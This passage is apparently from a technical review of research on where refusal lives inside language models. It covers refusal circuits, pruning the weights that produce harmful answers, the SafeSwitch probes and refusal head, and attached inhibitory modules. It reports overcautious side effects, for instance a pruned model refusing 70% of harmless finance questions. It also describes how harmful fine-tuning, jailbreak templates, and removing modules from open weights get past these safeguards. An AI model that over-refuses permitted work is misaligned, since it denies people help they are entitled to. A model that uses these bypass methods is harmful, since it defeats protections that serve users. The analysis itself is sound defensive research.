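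The safety layers could not be scored this way. The first stage of the method held up, as the gap between harmful and harmless questions opened at about the same depth for all ten collections, but the second stage did not. The code that counted refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge, and neither reproduced the published counts for Llama-2. With three sets of dangerous-sounding questions, refusals peaked when the band ended at layers 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama-2, and at 13, 16 or 28 in Llama-3. They therefore could not reproduce the exact band, though their results still support the finding that middle layers begin to separate harmful from harmless questions.

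One possible reason for the multiple peaks is that strengthening some layers raises refusal, while strengthening others lowers it. *SLDR* (2026), a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, separates these two kinds of layer and uses both. A search for one continuous band would work poorly on such a mixture.

### How bad is an overlap of 0.29?

Li and colleagues fairly conclude that current methods don't find a stable region independent of the dataset, but the low overlap scores make the regions look more arbitrary than they are. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would share 0.01% of all weights, while 1.99% would appear in at least one selection, giving an overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.005. For ten random selections, the expected overlap is about 10⁻¹⁹.

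The ten 1% regions that SNIP found in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an overlap of 0.29, which is the number of weights common to all ten divided by the number in their union. If the regions are equal in size, the common weights make up at least 29% of each region, and as much as 80% if every other weight appears in only one region. Ten-way overlap is a strict measure because adding a dataset can never enlarge the common part or shrink the union.

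Chance is a weak baseline because some weights matter for almost any text, which is why the overlap falls when the ordinary-task components are excluded. Part of Wanda's high overlap also arises because its scores depend partly on a weight's size, which is the same whichever dataset the researcher uses. A better baseline would be the overlap between regions found with ten unrelated collections of harmless text. Still, SNIP's overlap in that model remained at 0.17–0.24 after the exclusion, far above chance.

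The regions also tend to overlap less when the datasets are less alike. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3, adding a tenth collection from the same source as the others lowered the overlap by 3.3%, whereas adding the one from a different source lowered it by 23.7%. When each collection covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, more similar collections tended to give more similar SNIP and Wanda regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, from only ten pairs). A model may use partly different weights to refuse different kinds of request.

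A region can be useful without being unique. The audit compared locations and didn't test whether freezing any of the regions kept a model safe, and Li and colleagues say that their findings don't negate the methods' demonstrated effectiveness. A developer worried about instability could freeze all ten SNIP regions, which by the same arithmetic would cover at most 2.8% of the weights. But Wei's team froze 67% and still lost most refusals after 50 examples, so locating the regions more consistently would probably not have preserved those refusals.

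### Several refusal circuits in one model

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that a single model can contain several different sets of neurons that each produce refusals. They call such a set a refusal circuit. Their search gives every MLP neuron an on/off switch and trains the switches while the weights stay frozen. The loss is roughly

loss = error of the selected neurons at writing refusals + error of all the other neurons at writing harmful answers + a penalty for selecting many neurons

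The attention parts stay on throughout. The team applied this to models without safety training, which already refuse some harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, the search selected 0.74% of the neurons. In a small test, the intact model refused 48% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when only these neurons were switched on, and none when only these neurons were switched off.

On a second benchmark, switching the circuit off raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 49%. The contrast was weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, where switching the circuit off raised the rate from 33% to 89%, but switching off random neurons also raised it to 64%.

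These figures are less surprising than they look, because the search explicitly rewards a split in which the remaining neurons comply. The method itself therefore partly explains why refusal ends when the circuit is removed. A 100% refusal rate on harmful requests also can't show that the isolated circuit distinguishes them from harmless ones, since it may refuse everything.

Independent searches of the same model found redundant circuits, which all worked but had an average overlap of only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their neurons. This sharing may explain why removing one circuit can end refusal even when others exist, since the removal damages the others too.

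Yu and colleagues followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through the early stages of safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start to 78% later on, and the original circuit overlapped by only about 60% with circuits found several checkpoints later. Some of this drift could arise because the search finds different but equally good circuits, even if the model has changed little. Repeating the search from the same starting point on an unchanged model would help show how much. Li and Kim saw a related change in Llama-2, where more than 65% of the safety-critical units were no longer classified as such after fine-tuning on Dolly.

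### Why redundancy makes a single place hard to protect

In the toy model from the first section, safety training moved the balance between "refuse" and "comply" by four points, from −1 to 3. Suppose four separate routes through the network each supply one of those points, and the developer freezes one route. If harmful fine-tuning disables the other three, the balance falls to 0 and the model refuses half the time. If it reverses them, so that each subtracts a point, the balance falls to −3 and the chance of refusal to 5%, even though the frozen route still adds its point.

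Redundancy helps safety because deleting one route leaves three others, and the balance only falls to 2. But fine-tuning isn't limited to one route at a time, since it can change every unfrozen weight at once. The region can also drift, so a developer who maps it today may be protecting the wrong neurons after the next round of training.

Attempts to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning have similar problems. Lee and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its two strongest directions. This brought refusal back to 76–100% in four models after short training runs that changed only attention weights. When training ran for eight passes through the data instead of three, the repair brought Llama-3.1-8B back to only about 35% of its original refusal rate. When the attacker added a penalty that spread the change over more directions, the repair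 restored no refusals.

Redundancy is less of a problem for a developer who wants to choose where to apply safety training. Yu and colleagues trained only the neurons in one refusal circuit and compared this with training the same number of random neurons. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, with results for the two trained versions averaged over four runs.

| Model | Before | Random neurons trained | Circuit trained |
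|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Training the circuit was clearly better than training random neurons, but random neurons still produced between 60% and 80% of the improvement. The circuit's advantage also depended on the test. On harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, training the circuit in Llama-3-8B lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while ordinary LoRA training lowered it to 50.5%. However, LoRA led to more over-refusal (18.8%, against 1.6% for the circuit).

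## Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

Protecting the parts of a model responsible for refusal does not change the parts that produce the harmful answer when refusal fails. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that produce harmful answers and pruned them, which means setting them to zero. They worked mainly with the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

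### Choosing what to delete

The search uses the SNIP score from the previous section (a weight times the slope of the loss) but keeps its sign. The loss here measures how badly the model predicts a given harmful answer. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.02 scores −0.01, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer a little less likely. If the slope were +0.02, the unsigned score would be the same, but deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely.

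The team disabled each model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and averaged each weight's scores across those answers. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks in either direction. They then deleted the weights with the most negative harm scores, except those that ranked highly for ordinary instructions.

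This removed about 0.0005% of the weights, which would be around 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. The team measured the effect with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores an answer from 0 (harmless or a refusal) to 1 (fully compliant and useful to the person asking). Under one automated attack, the original Llama's answers averaged 0.281 and the pruned model's averaged 0.002.

Deleting an equal number of random weights, matched for size and position, had essentially no effect on harmfulness or ability, so the choice of weights mattered. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top-ranked ones also reduced harmfulness, but by less. The top-ranked set therefore doesn't contain every weight that contributes to harmful answers.

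The team also tried to prune factual recall in the same way. Trivia accuracy and harmful writing declined together, which suggests that harmful writing is easier to remove than some other abilities.

### From one type of harm to another

To find out whether different harms share weights, the researchers chose weights using one category of request and tested the pruned model on another. They removed any request that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen with malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the other pairings gave similar results. The weights selected for different harms consistently overlapped with each other, but had close to zero overlap with the weights for trivia.

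Orgad and colleagues conclude that the model has a single mechanism for harmful content. A narrower reading is that the shared weights help the model comply with requests it has learned to refuse. Their experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training spreads to unrelated topics, give this reading some support. Deleting the harmful-answer weights reduced the spread only occasionally. Deleting weights chosen specifically from examples of bad medical, financial or sporting advice worked much better, though the pruned models still learned to give the bad advice.

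Safety training seems to make harmful writing easier to separate from a model's other abilities. When Orgad and colleagues allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to five points, pruning cut harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 47.5% in the version without that training. They also pruned OLMo-3-7B at successive training stages and tested it with its refusals disabled. With a ten-point allowance, pruning cut harmfulness by 38.5% in the model taken after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% in the one taken after DPO. This is surprising because DPO barely changed the toxic vectors in GPT-2. The researchers caution that only a more controlled experiment could show whether DPO itself caused the difference.

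### Deleting only the late layers' share

The selected weights are spread through much of the network. In each model, the team deleted only the selected weights within a given range of layers. The table gives harmfulness scores under their strongest attack, which first disables most refusals. The unpruned Llama scored 0.67.

| Selected weights deleted | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) |
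|---|---|---|---|
| In all layers | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| In the first half | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| In the second half | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| In the best consecutive half | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Deleting only the targeted weights in the second half of the layers had no effect in Llama and was much less effective than the full deletion in both Qwen models. In Llama, the best half was layers 2–17 (counting from zero), and no eight consecutive layers within it scored below 0.61.

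Refusal was much more concentrated. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal as thoroughly as deleting them everywhere. These were layers 11–15 in Llama, 24–29 in the smaller Qwen model and 40–46 in the larger one.

This makes it less likely that deleting weights in the late layers alone would remove harmful writing. It doesn't rule out training those layers, though, because the experiment only deleted subsets of the weights selected from the whole model. A search restricted to the late half might have picked different weights, and training can add a correction where there was nothing to delete.

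The top row also shows that much harmful writing survived. On the new requests in the table, harmfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.35, a drop of only 48%. Under the same type of attack, the best setting for Llama cut harmfulness by 97% on requests from the collection the team had used to choose the weights. Part of this gap may come from the settings, since the 97% is the best result from many attempts.

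### What the pruned models lost

Deleting the weights slightly reduced the models' general abilities. Trivia accuracy dropped from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B, and average accuracy on a set of language and reasoning tests dropped by four or five points.

These averages hide a large increase in over-refusal. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model began with an apology in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%.

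Pruned models also refused to discuss harm. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B refused 99% of the time when asked to explain why a request was harmful, up from 1%. When the team supplied the first few words of the explanation, Qwen's explanations scored 3.9 out of 5, compared with 5.0 before pruning. Llama's score fell from 4.6 to 4.2. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

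Orgad and colleagues describe the models' understanding of harm as largely intact, which is a fair description of what the models can do with help. But a company that used one as a content moderator would have to deal with the extra refusals and false alarms.

### After harmless fine-tuning

The team also trained original and pruned models on Dolly, the harmless instruction dataset from the freezing experiments, and then gave them harmful requests with no attack. The table also includes scores from a separate experiment for similar requests before this training.

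| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama's score was 88% lower than the original's, compared with 59% lower for Qwen2.5-14B and only 32% lower for Qwen2.5-32B. In the largest model, fine-tuning raised the score by about 0.14 with pruning and 0.13 without it. Pruning made that model safer before fine-tuning but apparently didn't make it any more resistant to the harm fine-tuning caused.

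Other results, however, suggest that pruning protects larger models more. Under an attack with a very long prompt, pruning cut the score by 44% in Llama (0.425 to 0.239), 93% in Qwen2.5-14B (0.286 to 0.021) and 95% in Qwen2.5-32B (0.240 to 0.013). With a shorter version of that prompt, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the unpruned version (0.245 against 0.218). Among Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, harmful writing was easier to separate from ordinary ability in the larger ones.

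The amount of pruning also differed. Before excluding weights that ordinary tasks need, the search selected nearly six times as large a share of the weights in Llama as in Qwen2.5-32B. The team chose settings to show that harmful writing could be separated, not to maximize each model's protection, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the differences. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend with model size. Still, a developer who lets customers fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B would get little protection from this version of the method.

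### Retraining the layers that favour "Sure"

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, retrained a few layers instead of deleting weights throughout the network. Harmful answers often begin with a word such as "Sure", so they used the output head to read a next-word prediction from the hidden state at every layer. A layer's "toxic score" is the total probability of a list of agreeing words, averaged over harmful prompts:

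toxic score of layer ℓ = average over prompts of the sum of p_ℓ(word)

The score rose sharply at layer 28 in Mistral-7B and rose at layers 21–24 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models have 32 layers. But high scores near the end are weak evidence that those layers cause the harmful answer. A decision to comply could form in the middle layers and be detectable by this test only in later ones, as the work on next-token prediction in the first section suggests.

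The team first trained the highest-scoring layer to give harmful answers, which supplied a wider range of examples to train against. They then went back to the original model and edited layers 29–30 in Mistral and 30–31 in Llama-2 with a loss in three parts:

loss = log-probability of the harmful answers + λ × error on random harmless answers + β × KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text

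Lowering the first part makes the harmful answers less likely. The second trains the model to give harmless replies to harmful prompts, and the third limits damage to ordinary use.

The results for Mistral were mixed. The table gives an average harmfulness score, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst), and the share of attempts counted as successful.

| Test | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Success before | Success after |
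|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests | 3.14 | 2.43 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| HEx-PHI requests | 3.00 | 2.59 | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| GCG attack | 3.88 | 3.22 | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| PAIR attack | 4.42 | 3.65 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepInception attack | 4.22 | 4.26 | 100% | 98.0% |

In Mistral, harmfulness fell on the first four tests while the success rate rose, although Ouyang and colleagues present the method as reducing both. The edited model may have refused less often but given less harmful answers when it complied. In the depth experiments, training the last four layers to remove refusals had a similar effect in several models. In Llama-2, which was already much safer, most changes were small, and one attack succeeded more often (70% against 62%).

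Ratings of ordinary answers stayed almost the same in Mistral and rose slightly in Llama-2. Attacks succeeded less often after retraining only selected attention matrices and a rescaling step in the chosen layers than after retraining every part of those layers.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some models appear to prepare a refusal but then fail to give it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the hidden state and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall.

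The probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. It may therefore partly detect a harmful subject, which isn't the same as an intention to refuse. Changing the model is a better test. The team took each attention head's output at the point of the fall and gave it to the probe on its own:

contribution of a head = (probe weights) · (what the head adds to the hidden state) + constant

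A small number of attention heads, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly suppressed refusal. The researchers multiplied the output of these heads by a factor γ, where 1 leaves the output unchanged and 0 removes it (ablation). Ablating 3% of the heads cut harmful outputs to below 10%. For comparison, two of the models in the paper gave harmful answers to 31–32% of the requests in one benchmark before any repair.

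Unlike pruning harmful-answer weights, this intervention lets the model output a refusal it had already prepared and leaves its ability to write harmful answers intact. An attacker who disabled refusal by some other means could probably still get those answers.

Yin and colleagues don't regard ablation as a practical fix. Running a model with altered heads needs special software, a head may also be useful for other tasks, and ablating too many can make the output collapse. Another problem is self-repair, in which other parts of a model take over from an ablated one without any retraining. Later layers compute their additions from the current hidden state, so ablating an earlier head changes their input, and they may compensate.

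Suppose the toy model from the first section starts with a "comply" score of 2 and a "refuse" score of 4, and one head subtracts 3 from "refuse". The scores become (2, 1), and the chance of refusal is 27%. Ablating the head would restore (2, 4) and raise the chance to 88% if nothing else changed. But if a later head, normally inactive, subtracts 2 whenever the "refuse" score is high, the scores become (2, 2) and the chance is only 50%. Someone who ablated only the first head would underestimate its usual effect and get a weaker repair than expected.

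Yin and colleagues therefore preferred to fine-tune. From about 40,000 training examples, they picked the 700 with the largest falls in predicted refusal. Training on these reduced the rate of harmful answers in the same two models from 31–32% to 3–5%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by one point or less. Training on the full set reduced the rate to 1–2.5% but lowered accuracy by two points or more.

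### Deleted or only disconnected?

Pruning sets a weight to zero, so its old value cannot be recovered from the pruned model alone. An edit that adds something to the weights is easier to undo. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) added a multiple of one fixed vector to selected MLP rows in Llama-2-7B, changing about 67 million weights, or roughly 1% of the model. This activated neurons that are usually inactive during toxic text and reduced toxicity on one benchmark from 51.4% to 5.17%. Anyone who knows the vector and the rows can undo the edit by subtraction. In practice, pruning is just as reversible when the original model is public, because a user can copy the missing weights back.

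Deleting weights also doesn't remove what the model knows. In a lab talk, Orgad (2026) said that "this method is not an unlearning method" and that a pruned model would still know a lot about harm. Orgad also declined to present it as a defence against jailbreaks, though it might be the start of one.

Some of the measured benefit comes from stronger refusal. Under a simple attack, a pruned model usually went back to refusing. When the team also disabled refusals, the model often repeated itself or produced gibberish, while its answers on other subjects remained coherent. This is good evidence that pruning both makes refusal more likely and damages the model's ability to write harmful answers. The damage was incomplete, since scores under the strongest attack were still 0.13 to 0.46.

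Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, which restored part of the lost ability. They combined this with another attack and had a second language model rate from 1 to 10 how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. The median for the unpruned models was 9. The pruned models received more low scores, because some of their answers had the form of a harmful response but little usable content. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the original listed features and target websites. StrongREJECT still gave the pruned answer 0.81, against 0.95 for the original, so its scores can fail to reflect this difference. Thirty examples is a small training set, and an attacker with more data might recover more.

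## SafeSwitch: a second output head that is switched on for unsafe requests

Pruning changes a model for every request, including harmless ones, which may be why the pruned Llama refused so many questions about personal finance. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the original weights and trains a second output head, called the refusal head. This head replaces the original one only when two probes on the model's hidden states predict a harmful answer. The refusal head is therefore both a last-layer update and a separate suppression component.

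### Two probes and a threshold

A harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that will comply with it. Han and colleagues found signs that models represent these two conditions separately. When they plotted Llama-3.1-8B's late hidden states in two dimensions, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refusal and compliance. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this, reporting that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without greatly changing the model's internal representation of harmfulness.

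SafeSwitch has one probe for each condition and multiplies their estimates:

p(harmful answer) = p(request is harmful) × p(model complies)

The refusal head switches on if the product of the two estimates exceeds 0.5. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.63, so the head switches on. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36, so it stays off, since the model will probably refuse anyway. Two estimates of 0.7 give 0.49, so it also stays off, even though each condition is more likely than not.

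If these estimates are accurate, leaving the head off for the requests scored 0.36 and 0.49 means accepting a large chance of a harmful answer. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a harmful answer and a needless intervention are about equally bad. An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), points out that users can adjust the threshold. At 0.3, both requests would switch the head on, but so would more harmless ones.

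The compliance probe does little to prevent over-refusal, because models usually answer harmless requests. If the first probe wrongly gives a harmless question a 0.6 chance of being harmful and the second correctly gives a 0.95 chance of compliance, the product is 0.57 and the head switches on.

Each probe is a small network with 64 units in its middle layer, or about 262,000 weights for Llama-3.1-8B. The training data combined harmful requests from SORRY-Bench with some ordinary reading-comprehension questions. To keep the probes from relying on style or sentence structure, the team had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party.

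### What a new output head can change

In the earlier version of the paper, the refusal head T_R is an addition to the original head T. For a final hidden state h, the token scores become

(T + T_R)h = Th + T_R h

In the published version, T_R replaces the original head T. The two descriptions allow the same behaviour, because any replacement head equals the original plus some difference.

In the toy model from the first section, a harmful request produced the final hidden state (2, 1), whose two numbers were also the scores for "comply" and "refuse". Suppose the refusal head subtracts both numbers from the "comply" score and adds half of the first number to the "refuse" score. The scores become (−1, 2), and the chance of refusal rises from 27% to 95%. The hidden state is still (2, 1), because the output head acts only after the last layer.

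The same head would give the soup request, whose state was (4, 0), scores of (0, 2), raising the chance of a wrong refusal from 2% to 88%. The real refusal head is likely to have this problem too, because Han and colleagues trained it only on refusals, with explanations, that GPT-4o had written for harmful requests. That training did not reward it for answering harmless requests, so the probes have to keep the head off when a request is harmless.

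The head can change what the layers compute next by changing the words they continue from, although it can't change what they have already computed for a token. Qi and colleagues found that a refusal at the start usually keeps the rest of the answer harmless, even in a model without safety training. An output head that reliably changes the opening can therefore influence the whole answer.

An output-level change can also be selective without a gate. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared good and bad answers to find a few directions in the final hidden state. They then rescaled the state along those directions just before the output head, without changing any weights. In Qwen3-4B, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 57.3% to 72.2%. Overall accuracy, which also counts refusals of unsafe requests, rose from 60.6% to 71.6%. It rose by 4.6 points in a Gemma model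 and 1.8 points in a Llama model. The method works only if the final hidden state already contains the information needed to distinguish harmless requests from unsafe ones.

SafeSwitch suppresses harmful behaviour rather than removing it, since turning the refusal head off restores the original model exactly. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the head out. The refusal head is also fairly large, with about 6% of the model's weights, or hundreds of millions in an 8-billion-parameter model. The two probes together have fewer than a million.

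### The head with and without its gate

Han and colleagues also tested each model with the refusal head always on, to separate the effect of the head from the effect of the gate. The table shows the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model followed and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions that it answered.

| Model | Harmful followed, original | Harmful followed, gated | Harmful followed, always on | Harmless answered, original | Harmless answered, gated | Harmless answered, always on |
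|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 73.5% | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 70.5% | 61.5% | 40.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 74.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 79.0% | 55.5% | 2.0% |

With the gate, harmful compliance fell by 85–91% on SORRY-Bench and 61–74% on TrustLLM. The earlier version of the paper claims a reduction of "over 80%" on safety benchmarks, which is true only of SORRY-Bench. The published version gives about 80%, close to the average of 78% across the four models and two benchmarks.

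The gate prevented most of the damage to ordinary use. On Alpaca-eval, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate fell by 2 to 6 points with the gate and by 12 to 34 points with the head always on. Accuracy on trivia questions hardly changed with the gate, but Ministral's fell from 58.4% to 25.1% with the head always on. The gated models still over-refused, and the share of XSTest questions they answered was 9 to 24 percentage points lower than for the original models.

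The gate also let some harmful requests through. Averaged over the four models, harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench was 2.0% with the head always on and 8.6% with the gate, so about three quarters of the remaining failures seem to come from the gate rather than the head. This estimate fits the probes' miss rate of 7.0% on harmful answers in SORRY-Bench. The probes also raised false alarms on 21.4% of XSTest questions.

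Neither version of the paper compares the refusal head with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same probes, which is essentially how a blocking classifier works. A fixed message would block every request the probes flagged, so it should be at least as safe as the head.

The head's main advantage over a fixed message is probably that it explains its refusals. It raised the share of refusals that gave a reason from 33% to 70% in Llama and from 33% to 80% in Yi, though the share was already about 95% in the other two models. The head may also do less harm than a fixed message when a safe request is wrongly flagged. With the head always on, Llama still answered 36.5% of the XSTest questions and lost only 1.2 points on trivia. Ministral answered just 2% of the XSTest questions with the head always on, so the head would offer it little advantage over a fixed message.

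Han and colleagues also compared SafeSwitch with Circuit Breaker, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states when it starts to produce harmful output. When both were trained on Llama with the same data, Circuit Breaker reduced harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench to 25.0%, while SafeSwitch reduced it to 6.6%. Circuit Breaker kept a slightly higher Alpaca-eval score (31.1 against 30.6).

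SafeSwitch also reduced harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 35.3% to 7.6% in a model already trained with RepNoise, a method meant to remove harmful information from hidden states. A developer can therefore combine suppression with an attempt at removal. However, that model was already very cautious, and answered only 32.5% of the XSTest questions before SafeSwitch and 30.0% afterwards.

### Reading the probes late

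The probes worked better in later layers. The hidden states for safe requests, refused requests and answered harmful requests were mixed together in the early layers and separated only in later ones. Han and colleagues measured the probes with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers detected (100% is perfect). Probes on the last few layers scored above 85% before the model had written anything. Multiplying the estimates of two probes gave a score at least four points higher than using a single probe for harmful answers.

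Reading the compliance probe after the model had written three tokens raised F1 above 90% in Llama and above 87% in the other models. The extra tokens made the harmful-request probe less accurate, because that probe needs information only about the prompt. SafeSwitch can therefore read the harmful-request probe at the end of the prompt and the compliance probe three tokens later. Waiting beyond three tokens brought little benefit, and curves fitted to the results levelled off at 87–91%.

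Because SafeSwitch acts at the output head and doesn't need to change any earlier layer, it can use the most informative hidden states to detect unsafe requests. A component that acts in the middle of the network would have to rely on less accurate probes or run part of the computation again.

It also seems possible to predict compliance early in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a last-layer probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was 76–88%, where 50% is chance. This accuracy is useful, but a gate that relied on the probe would still make many mistakes.

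### Unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks

SORRY-Bench covers 45 kinds of harmful request and 20 ways of disguising them, including role play and appeals to authority. The probes were trained on data from the same benchmark, which probably included many of these disguises. The refusal head was also trained on requests from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM.

Four further benchmarks better test how SafeSwitch handles new requests. In Llama, harmful compliance fell from 12.0% to 1.3% on HEx-PHI, from 12.8% to 4.2% on Aya, from 4.0% to 0% on Malicious Instruct, and from 6.0% to 1.0% on HarmBench. The original model already refused most of these requests, so there was less harm to prevent.

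The refusal head itself didn't always transfer well. Han and colleagues trained versions of it on only one of the two main benchmarks and tested them on the other:

| Model | TrustLLM, no head | TrustLLM, head trained on SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench, no head | SORRY-Bench, head trained on TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2% | 8.9% | 58.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.1% | 26.1% | 72.6% | 52.1% |
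| Yi-1.5-9B | 36.8% | 34.3% | 71.8% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1% | 20.6% | 80.9% | 22.0% |

A SafeSwitch head trained on SORRY-Bench barely helped Qwen and Yi on TrustLLM, although Han and colleagues conclude that the method generalises well. Even a head trained on TrustLLM itself did no better, leaving harmful compliance at 25.7% in Qwen and 34.3% in Yi. Training on both benchmarks reduced it to about 9% in each model. Poor transfer therefore can't fully explain the weak results, and the amount or variety of training data may also matter.

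The probes are a more serious weak point. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested the released harmful-request probe for Llama and trained similar probes for two other models. The jailbreak column contains the same kind of requests as the first column, wrapped in standard jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain harmful requests missed | Jailbreak versions missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
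| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

SafeSwitch fails if this probe misses a harmful request. If the probe puts the chance of harm at 0.4, the product of the two probes' scores can't exceed 0.4, even when the compliance probe is certain that the model will comply. That is below the threshold, so the refusal head stays off. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also cause more false alarms. The jailbreaks tested were ready-made templates, and an attacker who designed prompts to fool the probe might succeed more often.

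Doda's three probes probably did well on plain requests because of their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on ordinary instructions and a single harmful dataset, without matched harmless rewrites. One of these probes, for Llama-3.1-8B, was 99.5% accurate on familiar data but detected only 29.0% of HarmBench requests, while Doda's detected at least 96%. The rewrites are a likely reason for the difference, though SORRY-Bench also covers more kinds of harm.

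Enlarging the probe doesn't reliably improve jailbreak detection. When Doda made the probe's middle layer 16 times as wide, detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. The probe seems to miss jailbreaks because it reads only the prompt's last token. In the 87 missed Llama jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request inside the template, the same probe detected harm at the request, but its score had dropped by the end of the prompt.

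Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored highly caught every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt. Doda did much better with a simple statistical model of how the hidden states change over the user's text. For Llama, it detected 98.1% of the jailbreaks and reduced false alarms on XSTest to 9.5%. Doda presents this as a way to diagnose the probe's failures rather than a finished defence, and did not test it with a refusal head.

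## Adapters and inhibitory modules attached to a frozen model

SafeSwitch's refusal head acts at the end of the network. Other designs put the suppression component beside the model or in the middle of it. Most of them freeze the original weights and train only the added component.

### Inhibition in brains and in models

*A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) simulates how areas of the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold back automatic responses, such as answering a phone that rings during a meeting. In the simulation, poor results on tests of inhibition could come from a failure to detect a conflict or from low motivation, as well as from a weak ability to stop the response.

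An attached safety module can likewise fail because its trigger misses a harmful request, or because the module, once triggered, is too weak to stop the answer. The analogy is limited, because the researchers wrote the task rules into the brain simulation by hand, whereas a safety module has to learn from examples what to inhibit. Anyone who has the model's weights can also delete the module and keep the rest of the model.

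MICo (Model with Inhibition Control, 2024) applied the idea to toxic text. Its developers labelled 2,850 examples as acceptable or unacceptable, wrote an acceptable version of each unacceptable one, and fine-tuned a language model on this data. Overall toxicity fell by more than 60% and severe toxicity by more than 75%. The biological term "inhibition" is a little misleading, because here it refers to behaviour the model learned through fine-tuning. The drop in toxic output also can't show whether the model lost the ability to write toxic text.

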